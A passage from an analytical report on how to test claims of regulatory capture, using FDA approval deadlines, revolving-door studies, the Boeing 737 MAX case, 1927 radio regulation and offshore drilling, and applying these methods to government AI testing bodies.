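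Carpenter conceded some of the errors but accused the FDA of missing "a whole bunch" of warnings in its own records. He released his raw data and a 151-page memo. In his corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious problems, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others. Those rates amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few missed warnings could noticeably change the comparison. The near-deadline group was only 28 percent of the total, so Carpenter and Throckmorton had presumably been classifying approvals differently.

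*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) repeated the work with 1,034 drugs from 1950 to 2008. It first estimated the monthly "hazard" of approval, meaning the chance that the FDA approves a drug in a given month if it hasn't done so yet. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the hazard in the sixth month was about eight times as high as in the fourth and nearly twelve times as high as in the eighth. Before the deadlines existed, the hazard was lower in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

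The most convincing evidence was that when the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10 in 1997, the surge of approvals moved with it. Nothing about the drugs required the surge to come two months earlier, so it is hard to explain the shift by saying that drugs that happen to need a year of study are more dangerous.

Carpenter and colleagues then looked at drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with other drugs. They also had more safety alerts. Some versions of these drugs disappeared from the market more often too, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. The calculations adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its novelty, its priority status and how many drugs the FDA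 had already approved from the same company.

Later studies disagree about the safety result. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs, of which 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. They found no link between these events and the timing of the review. One of the researchers, Clark Nardinelli, was the FDA economist who had written to the *New England Journal* in reply to Carpenter's original study. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 drugs approved from 2001 through 2010 that same year and found significantly more safety events after approvals near a deadline.

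The two 2017 studies counted different drugs and different safety events. Downing's team included biologics (medicines made from living cells), which the FDA team left out. Almost half of the 123 safety events that Downing's team counted were FDA safety communications, a milder category that the FDA team did not count. With so few withdrawals in either study, choices like these can determine the result. The surge before deadlines is well established, and the harm from it is likely but less certain.

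### Why the drug studies point to deadlines more than capture

The deadline studies come close to showing the second element of a capture claim, a shift, but they don't establish that the shift went against the public. The FDA seems to have made worse decisions late in a review than at other times. The deadlines also brought useful drugs to patients sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that this gain could outweigh the harm. An investigator would have to estimate both the gain and the harm before calling the deadlines bad for the public.

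It is also unclear whether the industry gained. Drug companies wanted faster reviews, but so did organized patients, and the law was meant to benefit both. A company whose drug leaves the market after a rushed approval may well wish the FDA had taken another month. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the deadlines may have unexpectedly harmed patient groups and perhaps the companies too.

The timing fits a rushed agency better than a captured one. If companies had simply won the FDA over, its reviewers should have been lenient throughout the review. They would have had no reason to change their behavior in the sixth month, or to change it at a different time when Congress moved the deadline. According to Harvard Magazine, Carpenter blamed the design of the law rather than greedy companies or an inept regulator.

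Evidence from other countries supports this reading. Cohen and colleagues found that regulators in the United States, Europe and East Asia together issued 18.64 percent of their drug approvals in December, more than twice the average for the other months. The researchers knew of no official year-end target at any of these agencies. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported side effects, even after the researchers adjusted for disease type and year. Regulators' desire to clear their desks explains this pattern more easily than capture does, because a theory of capture would have to explain why companies became more influential just before each country's holidays.

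Industry could still have a part in this. A hurried regulator could reject drugs as easily as approve them, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that pressure from companies and patient groups may be one reason regulators lean toward approval. Companies also took part in the bargain that produced the American deadlines. A capture claim would require evidence that the companies sought deadlines that harmed the public, which the approval data can't provide.

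An investigator could use the same design on an AI testing body. Developers often want results before a launch, so the launch date works as a deadline. The investigator would compare evaluations finished in the last few days before a launch with those finished earlier, and count how often someone later found a serious danger that the body had missed. Launches that slipped by a month would be especially informative, because if the testers' conclusions also slipped by a month, the launch date was setting the pace of the work. The investigator should publish the definitions of "last few days" and "serious danger" before counting, to avoid the sort of dispute that Carpenter had with the FDA.

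### An example with 12 models in each period

AI testing bodies have evaluated far fewer models than the FDA has drugs, so small samples are a serious problem. In a hypothetical case, independent evaluators raise a serious concern about each of 12 models over two years, and the government body tests the same models and confirms 10 of the concerns. Over the next two years, evaluators raise concerns about 12 other models and the body confirms only five, so the confirmation rate falls from 83 percent to 42 percent.

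Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables of counts, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a fall at least this large. The body confirmed 15 of the 24 concerns in all. If the period made no difference, any 15 of the 24 would be equally likely to be the confirmed ones, and there are 1,307,504 ways to choose them. In 58,432 of those, at least 10 of the 15 come from the first period, so the probability, or p-value, is about 0.045.

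That is the one-sided result, which counts only falls at least as large as this one. A two-sided test also counts equally large rises, which doubles the figure to about 0.089 because the two periods have the same number of models. Researchers commonly treat results below 0.05 as statistically significant, so the fall is significant under the one-sided test but not under the two-sided test. An investigator may use the one-sided test if they wrote down beforehand that they were looking only for weaker testing. An investigator who noticed the fall before choosing the test should use the two-sided figure.

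Both figures describe how often chance alone would produce such a difference, not the probability that the body is innocent. Both also depend on the 24 cases being independent. If five of the later models came from one developer and shared the same safeguards, a single judgment about those safeguards might account for most of the fall.

A single disputed case could also change the result. If the body had confirmed six concerns in the second period instead of five, the one-sided p-value would be 0.097 and the two-sided p-value 0.193, making a borderline finding weak. With twice as many models and the same rates (20 of 24, then 10 of 24), the two-sided p-value would be below 0.01, and one case would matter much less.

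Small samples can also hide a real decline. Starting from 10 of 12, the body would have to drop to four of 12 before the two-sided test gave a significant result. So when a defender of the body says that "there was no significant change", its confirmation rate may still have halved.

Testing many signs creates the opposite danger, a false alarm. If an investigator tests all seven signs in the table and nothing has really changed, the chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05 is about 30 percent, assuming the signs are unrelated. It is better to name one or two main signs in advance and treat the others as leads.

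So 12 models in each period are enough to justify asking the body what happened, but not to show that its testing has become weaker. More of the concerns that the evaluators raised in the second period may have been doubtful, in which case a careful body should have confirmed fewer. More statistics on the same 24 cases won't settle this. It would be better to have a third team retest the nine concerns that the body did not confirm, two from the first period and seven from the second, without telling the team which period each came from. If most of the seven are real, the body missed dangers that it should have caught, but if they are false alarms, it was right to confirm fewer concerns.

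## Showing that industry caused the change

If a retest shows that a testing body missed dangers it used to catch, the investigator knows that testing has become weaker but not why. To complete a capture claim, the investigator has to show that companies wanted the change and acted to get it, that officials with power over the testing knew what the companies wanted, and that those officials decided differently as a result. A company's request and the official's reply can provide evidence for nearly all of this, while the total spent on lobbying shows very little of it.

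### Contacts and lobbying totals

Lobbying figures are easy to find because many governments make lobbyists register. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, cite a count in which the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them. Of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023, 77 percent were with industry.

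These figures show that companies had far more access than anyone else, but they don't show what the companies asked for. A company might even lobby for a stricter test that its rival would fail. It is also unclear whether the lobbying or the rulemaking came first. Governments were drafting AI rules in 2023, which gave companies more to lobby about, so the prospect of regulation probably caused much of the increase in lobbying.

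Lobbying registers also miss most of the contact that matters to a testing body. US disclosure law covers contacts with Congress and senior executive officials, but not a phone call from a developer's engineer to an ordinary government evaluator. The body's own calendar would be more useful, provided the investigator checks how often the body and the developer normally meet. If they meet in 20 of the 26 two-week periods in a year, there is a 77 percent chance of a meeting in the two weeks before a randomly timed decision, even if the meetings don't influence decisions. An unusual run of meetings with the director just before the body shortened its tests would be more suspicious.

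Companies' public statements do not reliably show what they say in these meetings. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private.

### Staff who move between regulator and industry

People worry about the revolving door because officials who come from an industry may bring its outlook with them, and officials who hope to work there may go easy on their future employers. But ambition could also make officials stricter if companies and law firms want to hire people with a reputation for skill.

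In 1979 the political scientist William Gormley published an early test using the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US broadcasting. He found that the arrival of people from the broadcasting industry was associated with more decisions in the industry's favor. In 1986 Jeffrey Cohen examined both how commissioners came to the job and where they went afterwards. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports his finding that an industry background did little to explain their votes.

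A basic weakness of comparisons like Gormley's is that presidents choose the commissioners. A president who wants a friendly commission may pick a former broadcaster for that reason, and the commissioner's votes would then reflect the president's choice, not anything that happened during the earlier job. These two explanations are hard to separate because only a handful of commissioners serve at a time.

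A better design compares how the same official treats different firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, did this with more than a million applications to the US patent office. Most inventors hire a law firm to handle their application, and many of the examiners who judge the applications later join such firms. The pay is a strong attraction. In 2024 an examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney could earn up to $160,000.

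Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. Choosing easier cases is unlikely to explain the difference, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical specialty. The patents examiners granted to their future employers also received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners accepted weaker inventions.

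An examiner might still have favored a firm for some other reason, and the firm might then have hired the examiner out of gratitude. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms that an examiner could have hoped to join but never joined. Grant rates were 6.2 to 11 percent higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer. Examiners who left also granted more patents to firms near their old university, where they were more likely to find work, but examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The favoritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

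This is strong evidence that the hope of a job changed official decisions. It is weaker evidence about what the law firms intended, since a firm can benefit from an examiner's ambition without asking for anything. Tabakovic and Wollmann say their results don't imply explicit agreements, because tacit understandings or social norms would produce the same pattern. They also caution that a ban on taking such jobs could keep talented people out of the patent office, and note that the prospect of a job may make examiners work harder.

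De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why investigators seldom find written proof of a deal to reward an official with a job. A bribe requires an agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, whereas an official who hopes for a job only has to notice whom the firms have hired before. It is therefore unreasonable to demand a written promise of employment before taking revolving-door influence seriously, but without one, the investigator needs a pattern across many decisions.

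Studies of other agencies have found less favoritism, or even the opposite. Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, through 284 civil cases. As Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the result, law firms that defend companies against the SEC tended to hire its harsher prosecutors. This fits the idea that lawyers advertise their skill by winning. But it doesn't rule out favoritism toward particular firms, because a generally tough lawyer could still go easy on one future employer's clients.

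Two 2014 studies of bank examiners also found no evidence of capture. Analysts at credit rating agencies, which are private companies, gave higher ratings to firms they later joined, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. One of the two studies that found this also found that the analysts who moved were more accurate overall. An agency that refused to hire anyone likely to leave for industry might therefore miss some of the best candidates.

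Investors seem to think that companies benefit from hiring former regulators. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites research in which companies' share prices rose unusually when they appointed former officials, in both the United States and the EU. But a former official could be valuable for having friends at the agency or for understanding its rules well, and we can't tell from share prices which it is.

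The direction of movement between industry and regulator also matters. Makkai and Braithwaite's *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) used data on Australian nursing home inspectors to separate three attitudes that people often lump together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with homes' problems in meeting the standards, and not being tough about enforcement. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough, but identification and sympathy were linked to wanting a future industry job, not to having held one.

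Hiring from industry can also reduce an industry's influence, according to a mathematical model by Hübert, Rezaee and Colner. This could happen at a testing body. If no one on the staff has trained a large model, the body has to take a developer's word that a test is technically impossible, but a former developer employee may know that it isn't. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) concludes that whether the revolving door is desirable can vary by agency, so it is unwise to assume that AI evaluators behave like patent examiners or SEC lawyers.

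A testing body could check its own staff by adapting the patent study. It would assign evaluators to models at random, record each evaluator's judgments, and later compare how evaluators had treated their eventual employers with how they had treated other developers. The ZIP code comparison would work badly, because several leading American developers have their headquarters in or near San Francisco and an evaluator might hope to join any of them. The sample would also be small. If four evaluators left for industry after judging five models each, the study would have only 20 judgments, and perhaps four or five of those would concern the eventual employer.

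Staff movement is better evidence when it comes with a specific request. In interviews with Wei and colleagues, two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who became involved with the French developer Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have benefited the company. Because the request is known, an observer can check drafts of the law to see whether Mistral got what it wanted.

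### Wording that passes from company submissions into rules

When a company's request appears in a later rule, an investigator can connect the company's actions to the government's. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) gives an example from the AI Act. Responding to an early draft, Google asked the EU to "[m]ake clear that open-source software is out of scope", arguing that such software was critical to innovation. The final Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licenses.

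The match is suggestive, but it doesn't show that Google caused the exemption. Many developers and users of free software also had reasons to want it. The exemption is also narrower than the request, because it doesn't cover high-risk systems, prohibited uses, or systems with certain transparency duties. Even if Google did persuade the legislators, a critic would still have to show that the exemption harmed the public.

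A match between a company's submission and the government's text is more convincing if the wording was missing from drafts written before the submission, if it is unusual enough that two people would be unlikely to write it independently, and if no other group asked for the same thing. The investigator should also count the company's failed requests, since a company that asks for 50 changes will probably get a few of them by luck or because they were sensible.

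Political scientists have studied industry influence for years through the comments that US agencies must invite when they propose a rule. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) summarize the results in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. Early studies found little sign that businesses had more influence than others. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, with more data, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have a disproportionate effect on final rules. These findings leave open whether the businesses simply had better arguments, an objection Wallach raised to one of Yackee's studies. Respondents to a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations, which companies are often well placed to supply.

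An agency that cites a company's comment has not necessarily followed it. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that in roughly two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy. Treating each citation as evidence of influence would therefore be wrong most of the time. Studies that use software to compare large numbers of comments with final rules have found weak links at best between what commenters ask for and what the rules contain.

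For a testing body, the equivalent documents are draft guidance, test plans and evaluation reports. Suppose a body circulates a draft test plan that gives its evaluators 15 working days with each model. One developer comments that "a five-day window reflects operational realities", and the final plan gives evaluators five days and repeats the phrase. If the phrase was in no earlier draft and no one else proposed five days, the developer very probably influenced the plan. An investigator would need to know what the developer said internally to determine its intentions.

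### Documents that show a request and its effect

The congressional investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX provides examples of such documents. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Many pilots had never heard of MCAS, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had allowed Boeing to leave it out of their manual. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained Boeing's internal records and published its final report in September 2020.

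The records show Boeing's motive in unusual detail. The company wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required it. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

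In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX asked the FAA by email whether Boeing could remove MCAS from the manual and from pilot training, and the FAA agreed. That November, after seeing MCAS behave erratically in a simulator, the pilot told a colleague in a chat message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In January 2017 he still reminded the FAA to delete MCAS from its training report, and the final version didn't mention it.

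This is far better evidence than a lobbying total or a job change. It shows what Boeing stood to lose, what it asked for, whom it asked, and what the FAA did in response. The FAA's decision came after Boeing's request and closely matches it. It is also easy to argue that the public needed pilots to know about software that could take control of the plane's nose.

People still disputed what the documents proved. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. But in 2022 a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him how much they had expanded the software's role. An organization can keep information from a regulator without any one employee knowing all of it, so an investigator who finds an incriminating message should also find out what its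 author knew.

Deceiving a regulator may not count as capturing it. Carpenter and Moss test for the industry's intent, so the FAA could have been captured even though its officials were deceived. But they also require that regulation favor the industry repeatedly, and the manual case concerns one piece of software. The committee's other findings are closer to what most people mean by capture. It reported that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical specialists, including in a dispute over how well the MAX's rudder cables were protected from debris if an engine broke apart. In that dispute the managers knew the facts and still gave way, though an investigator would need to ask whether they had a sound engineering reason.

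At an AI testing body, comparable evidence might start with an internal message in which a developer's manager complains that a test of whether its model helps people make pathogens will delay a launch. It might also include an email asking the body to drop the test and an official's reply agreeing to do so. The investigator should also check the body's earlier drafts, because if staff had removed the test before the email arrived, the email did not cause the change.

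### When regulators come to think like the industry

Cultural capture rarely leaves documents like Boeing's, because industry doesn't have to ask regulators for anything. Kwak describes three channels through which it works. Regulators tend to accept the views of people who seem to belong to their own group (*group identity*), who seem superior to them (*status*), or whom they expect to meet again (*relationships*).

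Wei and colleagues asked about status, relationships and identification with industry in their interviews on US AI policy. Status came up as a concern in seven of the 17 interviews. One expert said that elected officials want to be close to the "cool tech CEO", and another said that industry figures dismiss outside experts as old and out of touch, while claiming that people who build AI know there is nothing to fear. Relationships mattered for lobbyists and for at least one well-connected executive. No one suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak describes in finance. That may have changed since the interviews in early 2024, when testing bodies were new and had few staff.

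Regulators should often accept what companies tell them, which makes capture harder to diagnose. A developer's engineers usually know more about their model than anyone else, and an evaluator who ignored them would make mistakes. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study described a congressional hearing at which former government officials, now working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed real expertise with points that suited the company. A good regulator would accept the expertise and reject the rest.

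Hiding who made an argument can help distinguish persuasion from deference. Suppose developers raise 60 objections to a body's draft findings over a year, and the evaluators accept 40. The body could give all 60 to a separate panel, with the underlying test data but without the developers' names. If the panel accepts 37 of the same 40, the evaluators were probably persuaded by the arguments themselves. If it accepts only 15, they may have been responding to who made the arguments. The body could also run this test on objections from university researchers, since evaluators who defer to status should reject some good arguments from people with less of it.

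Evaluators' later behavior can also help. Suppose a developer persuades them to drop a test because all recent models get the same score on it. If someone else then runs the test and a new model scores much higher, evaluators who were persuaded by that argument should want the test back. Evaluators who had simply come to share the developer's view that the danger is exaggerated would probably find another reason to leave it out.

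To test whether relationships with developers affect how evaluators describe results, a testing body could choose at random which evaluators present their findings to developers in person and which only write them up. If the presenters consistently described similar results more gently, personal contact would be a likely cause. None of these checks can show that a company deliberately cultivated the evaluators, which a strict capture claim would require. But they can show that something other than evidence is influencing the findings, and the body would want to correct that whatever the companies intended.

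### What research on AI companies has established

Researchers including Wei, Tran, and Yew and Judge have begun to study the AI industry's influence directly. The most ambitious study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), catalogs the methods that companies use and looks for them in news reports. None of the four studies follows a testing body's decisions over time, so none could show that such a body has been captured. The table compares them with Carpenter and Moss's three-part test.

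| Study | Public-interest baseline | Shift toward industry | Industry action and intent | Most that it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Experts suggested 14 different goals; the study doesn't choose among them | None shown; most experts did not think US policy was captured | Experts' accounts of what companies do and want | Attempts at influence |
| Birhane and colleagues | General, based partly on public support for regulation | No comparison of policy before and after | News reports of what companies and officials did | Attempts, and some close ties between officials and companies |
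| Tran and colleagues | None | None; many of the proposals have not led to a rule | Comments that companies submitted | Attempts through one channel |
| Yew and Judge | None for a particular rule | The open-source exemption in the AI Act | Companies' written requests and arguments | Attempts, and possible influence on one law |

Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. *Agenda-setting*, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. For example, experts worried that companies' own voluntary safety policies were becoming the starting point for regulation. Direct advocacy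 came up in 13 interviews, and influence through academia in 10.

These counts measure how many interviews raised each method, not how often companies use it or whether it works. The list probably reminded some experts of methods they wouldn't have mentioned otherwise, and the sample was not random. Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many were concerned about how much influence the industry already had. They were more worried about weak regulation, or none, than about rules that keep out competitors, which only three interviews discussed. The study describes early 2024, before the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI.

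Birhane and colleagues listed 27 methods of capture and searched for them in 100 news articles. They took 25 articles from their own collection and sampled the other 75 from Reuters' coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the AI Act. They found 249 instances. The most common involved companies influencing public debate or getting around existing laws.

The number 249 depends heavily on what counts as capture. The list includes hyping a technology, complaining in public about unfair rules, and disregarding existing laws. Breaking a privacy law may be seriously wrong, but it doesn't by itself make a regulator serve the company's interests. The two people who independently coded each article also often disagreed. Before discussing their answers, they had chosen exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no method in common for 35. They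 then agreed on final answers, which probably removed some mistakes but doesn't show that another team would reach the same result.

The choice of articles also affected the results, with lobbying appearing in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3 percent of those from Reuters. Neither figure measures how common lobbying is, since journalists report on what is new or dramatic and most lobbying is routine. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't measure the extent of capture or show that any method changed a regulatory outcome. Yet they conclude by describing the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and urging policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their data support the more modest conclusion that the press reports many ways in which AI companies try to influence governments, and that in some cases officials have a personal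 stake in the companies. An investigator could use the list of methods to decide where to look.

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that companies can achieve *information capture* by submitting so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else. If companies were doing this through public comments on AI, one might expect them to supply more evidence than other commenters. To test this, Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

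Tran and colleagues found that, among comments of the same length, those from universities cited about 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses, and those from civil society groups about 2.3 times as many. Businesses were no more likely than other organizations to cite their own work. About half of all self-citations came from 38 organizations, including universities, civil society groups and companies. They conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

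This is useful evidence against one version of the charge, but citations are an imperfect measure of a company's information advantage. The most valuable information a developer can give an agency is often unpublished, such as how its model behaved in an internal test, and needs no citation. Companies can also leave the detailed arguments to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. And because many of the 40 proposals have not produced a rule, Tran and colleagues could not test whether any comment made a difference. Companies may have had little influence through comments, or they may have had a lot while citing few sources.

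Yew and Judge argue, without a statistical test, that technologies companies present as protecting the public can also help them avoid existing laws or shape future ones. They apply this argument to AI evaluations. In 2023 OpenAI called the science of evaluating AI risks "nascent" and urged the government to help develop it. In 2024 Anthropic cited the immaturity of the science as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early" when it responded to SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety. Yew and Judge argue that by making evaluations look rigorous, government testing institutes can help persuade the public that voluntary commitments are enough.

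The companies' statements are good evidence of what they wanted from legislators, because the companies made them in writing and under their own names. They aren't evidence of bad faith, because the science of testing AI really was immature and someone who cared only about the public could have given the same advice. Yew and Judge don't claim that evaluations are useless or that companies are necessarily insincere about them. But their argument identifies a risk that an investigator could overlook by studying only the testing body. A body could test every model honestly and still help the industry if legislators treated its existence as a reason not to pass a law. In that case, the investigator should look for industry influence on the legislators.

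## Ruling out politics, weak resources and honest agreement

If a company emails a testing body to ask for a change and the body makes it, the body might have done so anyway. Elected leaders may have ordered the change, or the body may have lacked money or staff, depended on the company for information, or kept quiet for security reasons. The change may also have been good for both the public and the companies. Several of these explanations can be true at once, along with capture, so an investigator has to look for observations that they predict and capture doesn't.

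### What each explanation predicts

If *political control* explains a change, the change should come soon after an election, an appointment or an order. It should also affect subjects in which the companies have no stake, and sometimes hurt the companies. A captured body should keep favoring the companies when its political leaders change. Political control matters as an alternative explanation for the US center because Reuters reported in October 2026 that some of the center's officials were to move to the White House. But industry can also influence a body through politicians. Shapiro (2012) notes in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* that businesses can press members of Congress to lean on an agency, or persuade the White House to appoint administrators who are hostile to its mission. So even if a minister's order suggests that the body's staff were not responsible for a change, industry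 may still have been behind it.

A body short of money or staff should fall behind on everything, including work that developers want, such as finishing a favorable report before a launch. Its testing should recover when its budget does. Under capture, the tests that developers dislike should suffer most, and extra money would not restore them. Shapiro counts defunding agencies among the routes to capture, so it also helps to know who asked for a budget cut.

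If *information dependence* explains a body's deference to a developer, the body should defer most on questions it can't check itself, and less once it gets better access or hires its own experts. Information dependence can't explain why a body would keep accepting a developer's claims after its own tests have contradicted them.

An oversight body that keeps findings secret for security reasons should withhold whatever would help an attacker, no matter whom it embarrasses. It would cut a dangerous technique even from a report that praised a developer's safeguards, and it would publish an embarrassing finding that would not help an attacker. A captured body would withhold that embarrassing finding too. Someone with a security clearance and no ties to the developers could check for this by reading a sample of the withheld findings.

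The last rival explanation is honest agreement. Tai (2019) distinguishes pulling a decision toward an industry from causing regulators to choose a policy that seems to favor the industry but reflects the public's view. If the companies' and the public's interests overlap, we should expect groups with nothing to gain from the companies' profits to support the same decision, and the body to rule against the companies in cases where those interests diverge.

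### The radio band in 1927

The Federal Radio Commission's refusal to make room for more stations was long a standard example of capture. In 1926 the attorney general decided that the Commerce Department could not assign frequencies. About 250 new stations then went on the air, and many others switched to frequencies they preferred. Congress created the Commission in February 1927 to end the chaos. The Commission had to fit 732 stations into 89 channels. It could have made room for more by widening the broadcasting band, but it left the band unchanged. That protected existing stations from competitors, and scholars commonly attributed the decision to the broadcasters' quiet influence.

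Moss and Decker (2014), in *Capturing History*, object to the method behind such conclusions. Scholars had followed Stigler's advice to infer a policy's purpose from who benefited, and they risked circular reasoning if they then cited the resulting history as evidence for his theory. Moss and Decker examined the record and found evidence of capture that Moss and Carpenter describe as "essentially zero". Nothing showed that broadcasters had tried to exert improper influence, and they hardly needed to, since every major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, supported the decision. The historian Richard John explains in ProMarket that manufacturers feared stations on new frequencies would make existing radio sets obsolete. Listeners who owned those sets had the same reason to object to new frequencies.

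The Federal Radio Commission's first annual report (1927) supports most of this account. It describes four days of public hearings at which representatives of "the radio art, science, and industry" were united against a wider band. They disagreed about other questions, such as limits on transmitter power, so the hearings were not a formality. The witnesses included a labor federation and the American Civil Liberties Union as well as broadcasters and manufacturers. On April 5 the Commission decided to stay between 550 and 1,500 kilocycles for the time being, except for stations that specifically asked to go outside that range. It cited the "manifest inconvenience to the listening public" of an immediate change.

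The report is weaker evidence about ordinary listeners. An official read 3,000 letters and telegrams and listed the most common suggestions, which included moving transmitters out of cities and restricting advertising but not changing the width of the band.

The Commission may still have favored the industry in other decisions. According to the history website Bunk, it held unpublicized meetings with executives and engineers from the new networks NBC and CBS before producing its 1928 plan for allocating stations' hours and power. The economist Thomas Hazlett has also argued that the 1927 law was a bargain in which established broadcasters accepted licensing in return for barriers to newcomers, and politicians gained some authority over broadcasting.

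Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, reply that legislators were afraid of a few owners controlling a powerful political medium. They note that the law barred foreigners from holding licenses, which reduced the number of possible buyers for a station and so was unlikely to benefit station owners. Provisions the industry had reason to dislike are useful evidence because capture doesn't predict them. Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, treats Congress's decision to re-enact the whole law in 1934 as key evidence of what it intended. After seven years' experience, Congress probably wasn't repeating a simple mistake, but it could have kept the law either to honor a bargain or because it still feared a monopoly.

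### Offshore drilling

The Minerals Management Service is a harder case because bribery is known to have occurred there. The agency leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected revenue from them and regulated their safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil. A month later the Interior Department split the agency up. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) recounts that the interior secretary blamed the agency's conflicting missions, but Carrigan disputes that its oversight failed mainly because it also collected revenue.

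Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster?*, observes that most people went straight to asking why the industry had captured the agency, and paid less attention to how far it had done so and how much that mattered to the spill. For his chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, he examined congressional hearings, the agency's budgets and public opinion on oil and gas. He traces part of the agency's pro-industry record to voters and to elected legislators, who gave it aims that could conflict.

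Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, describes a long shift in public and political attitudes toward oil production and away from drilling safety. The spill interrupted this shift only briefly, which suggests that the preference for production was real. A Middlebury College blog post, *Why Agencies Fail*, adds that the agency did what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up BP's permit.

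Shapiro considers the agency a clear case of capture. In his view, the oil industry largely drove its policy, and the deaths and the spill leave little doubt that the public lost. He cites the Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010), which concluded that over several administrations the agency came to see the industry as its constituency. He would also presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts policies favored by the companies it regulates, unless the agency can rebut the charge. He reasons that most regulatory statutes call for as much protection as is reasonable, while companies want rules to be as weak as possible, so an agency that keeps agreeing with them is probably neglecting its duty.

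This presumption fits the drilling agency poorly. Its mandate included both promoting drilling and making it safe, and Shapiro himself says this conflict deterred it from regulating strictly. He also doubts that public opinion is independent of business, because conservative interests have spent billions of dollars since the 1980s persuading people to distrust regulation. He may be right about the spending, but an investigator who relied on this argument could treat almost any popular pro-business policy as capture.

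The agency's technical rules are better evidence for his side. Two weeks after the blowout, it finalized a rule on the undersea pressures that threaten deepwater drilling. It had taken the wording from the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade group, as it had dozens of times before, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *How Oil Regulator's Partnership With Industry Led To Failure*. The agency received two favorable public comments, one from an industry committee and one from BP.

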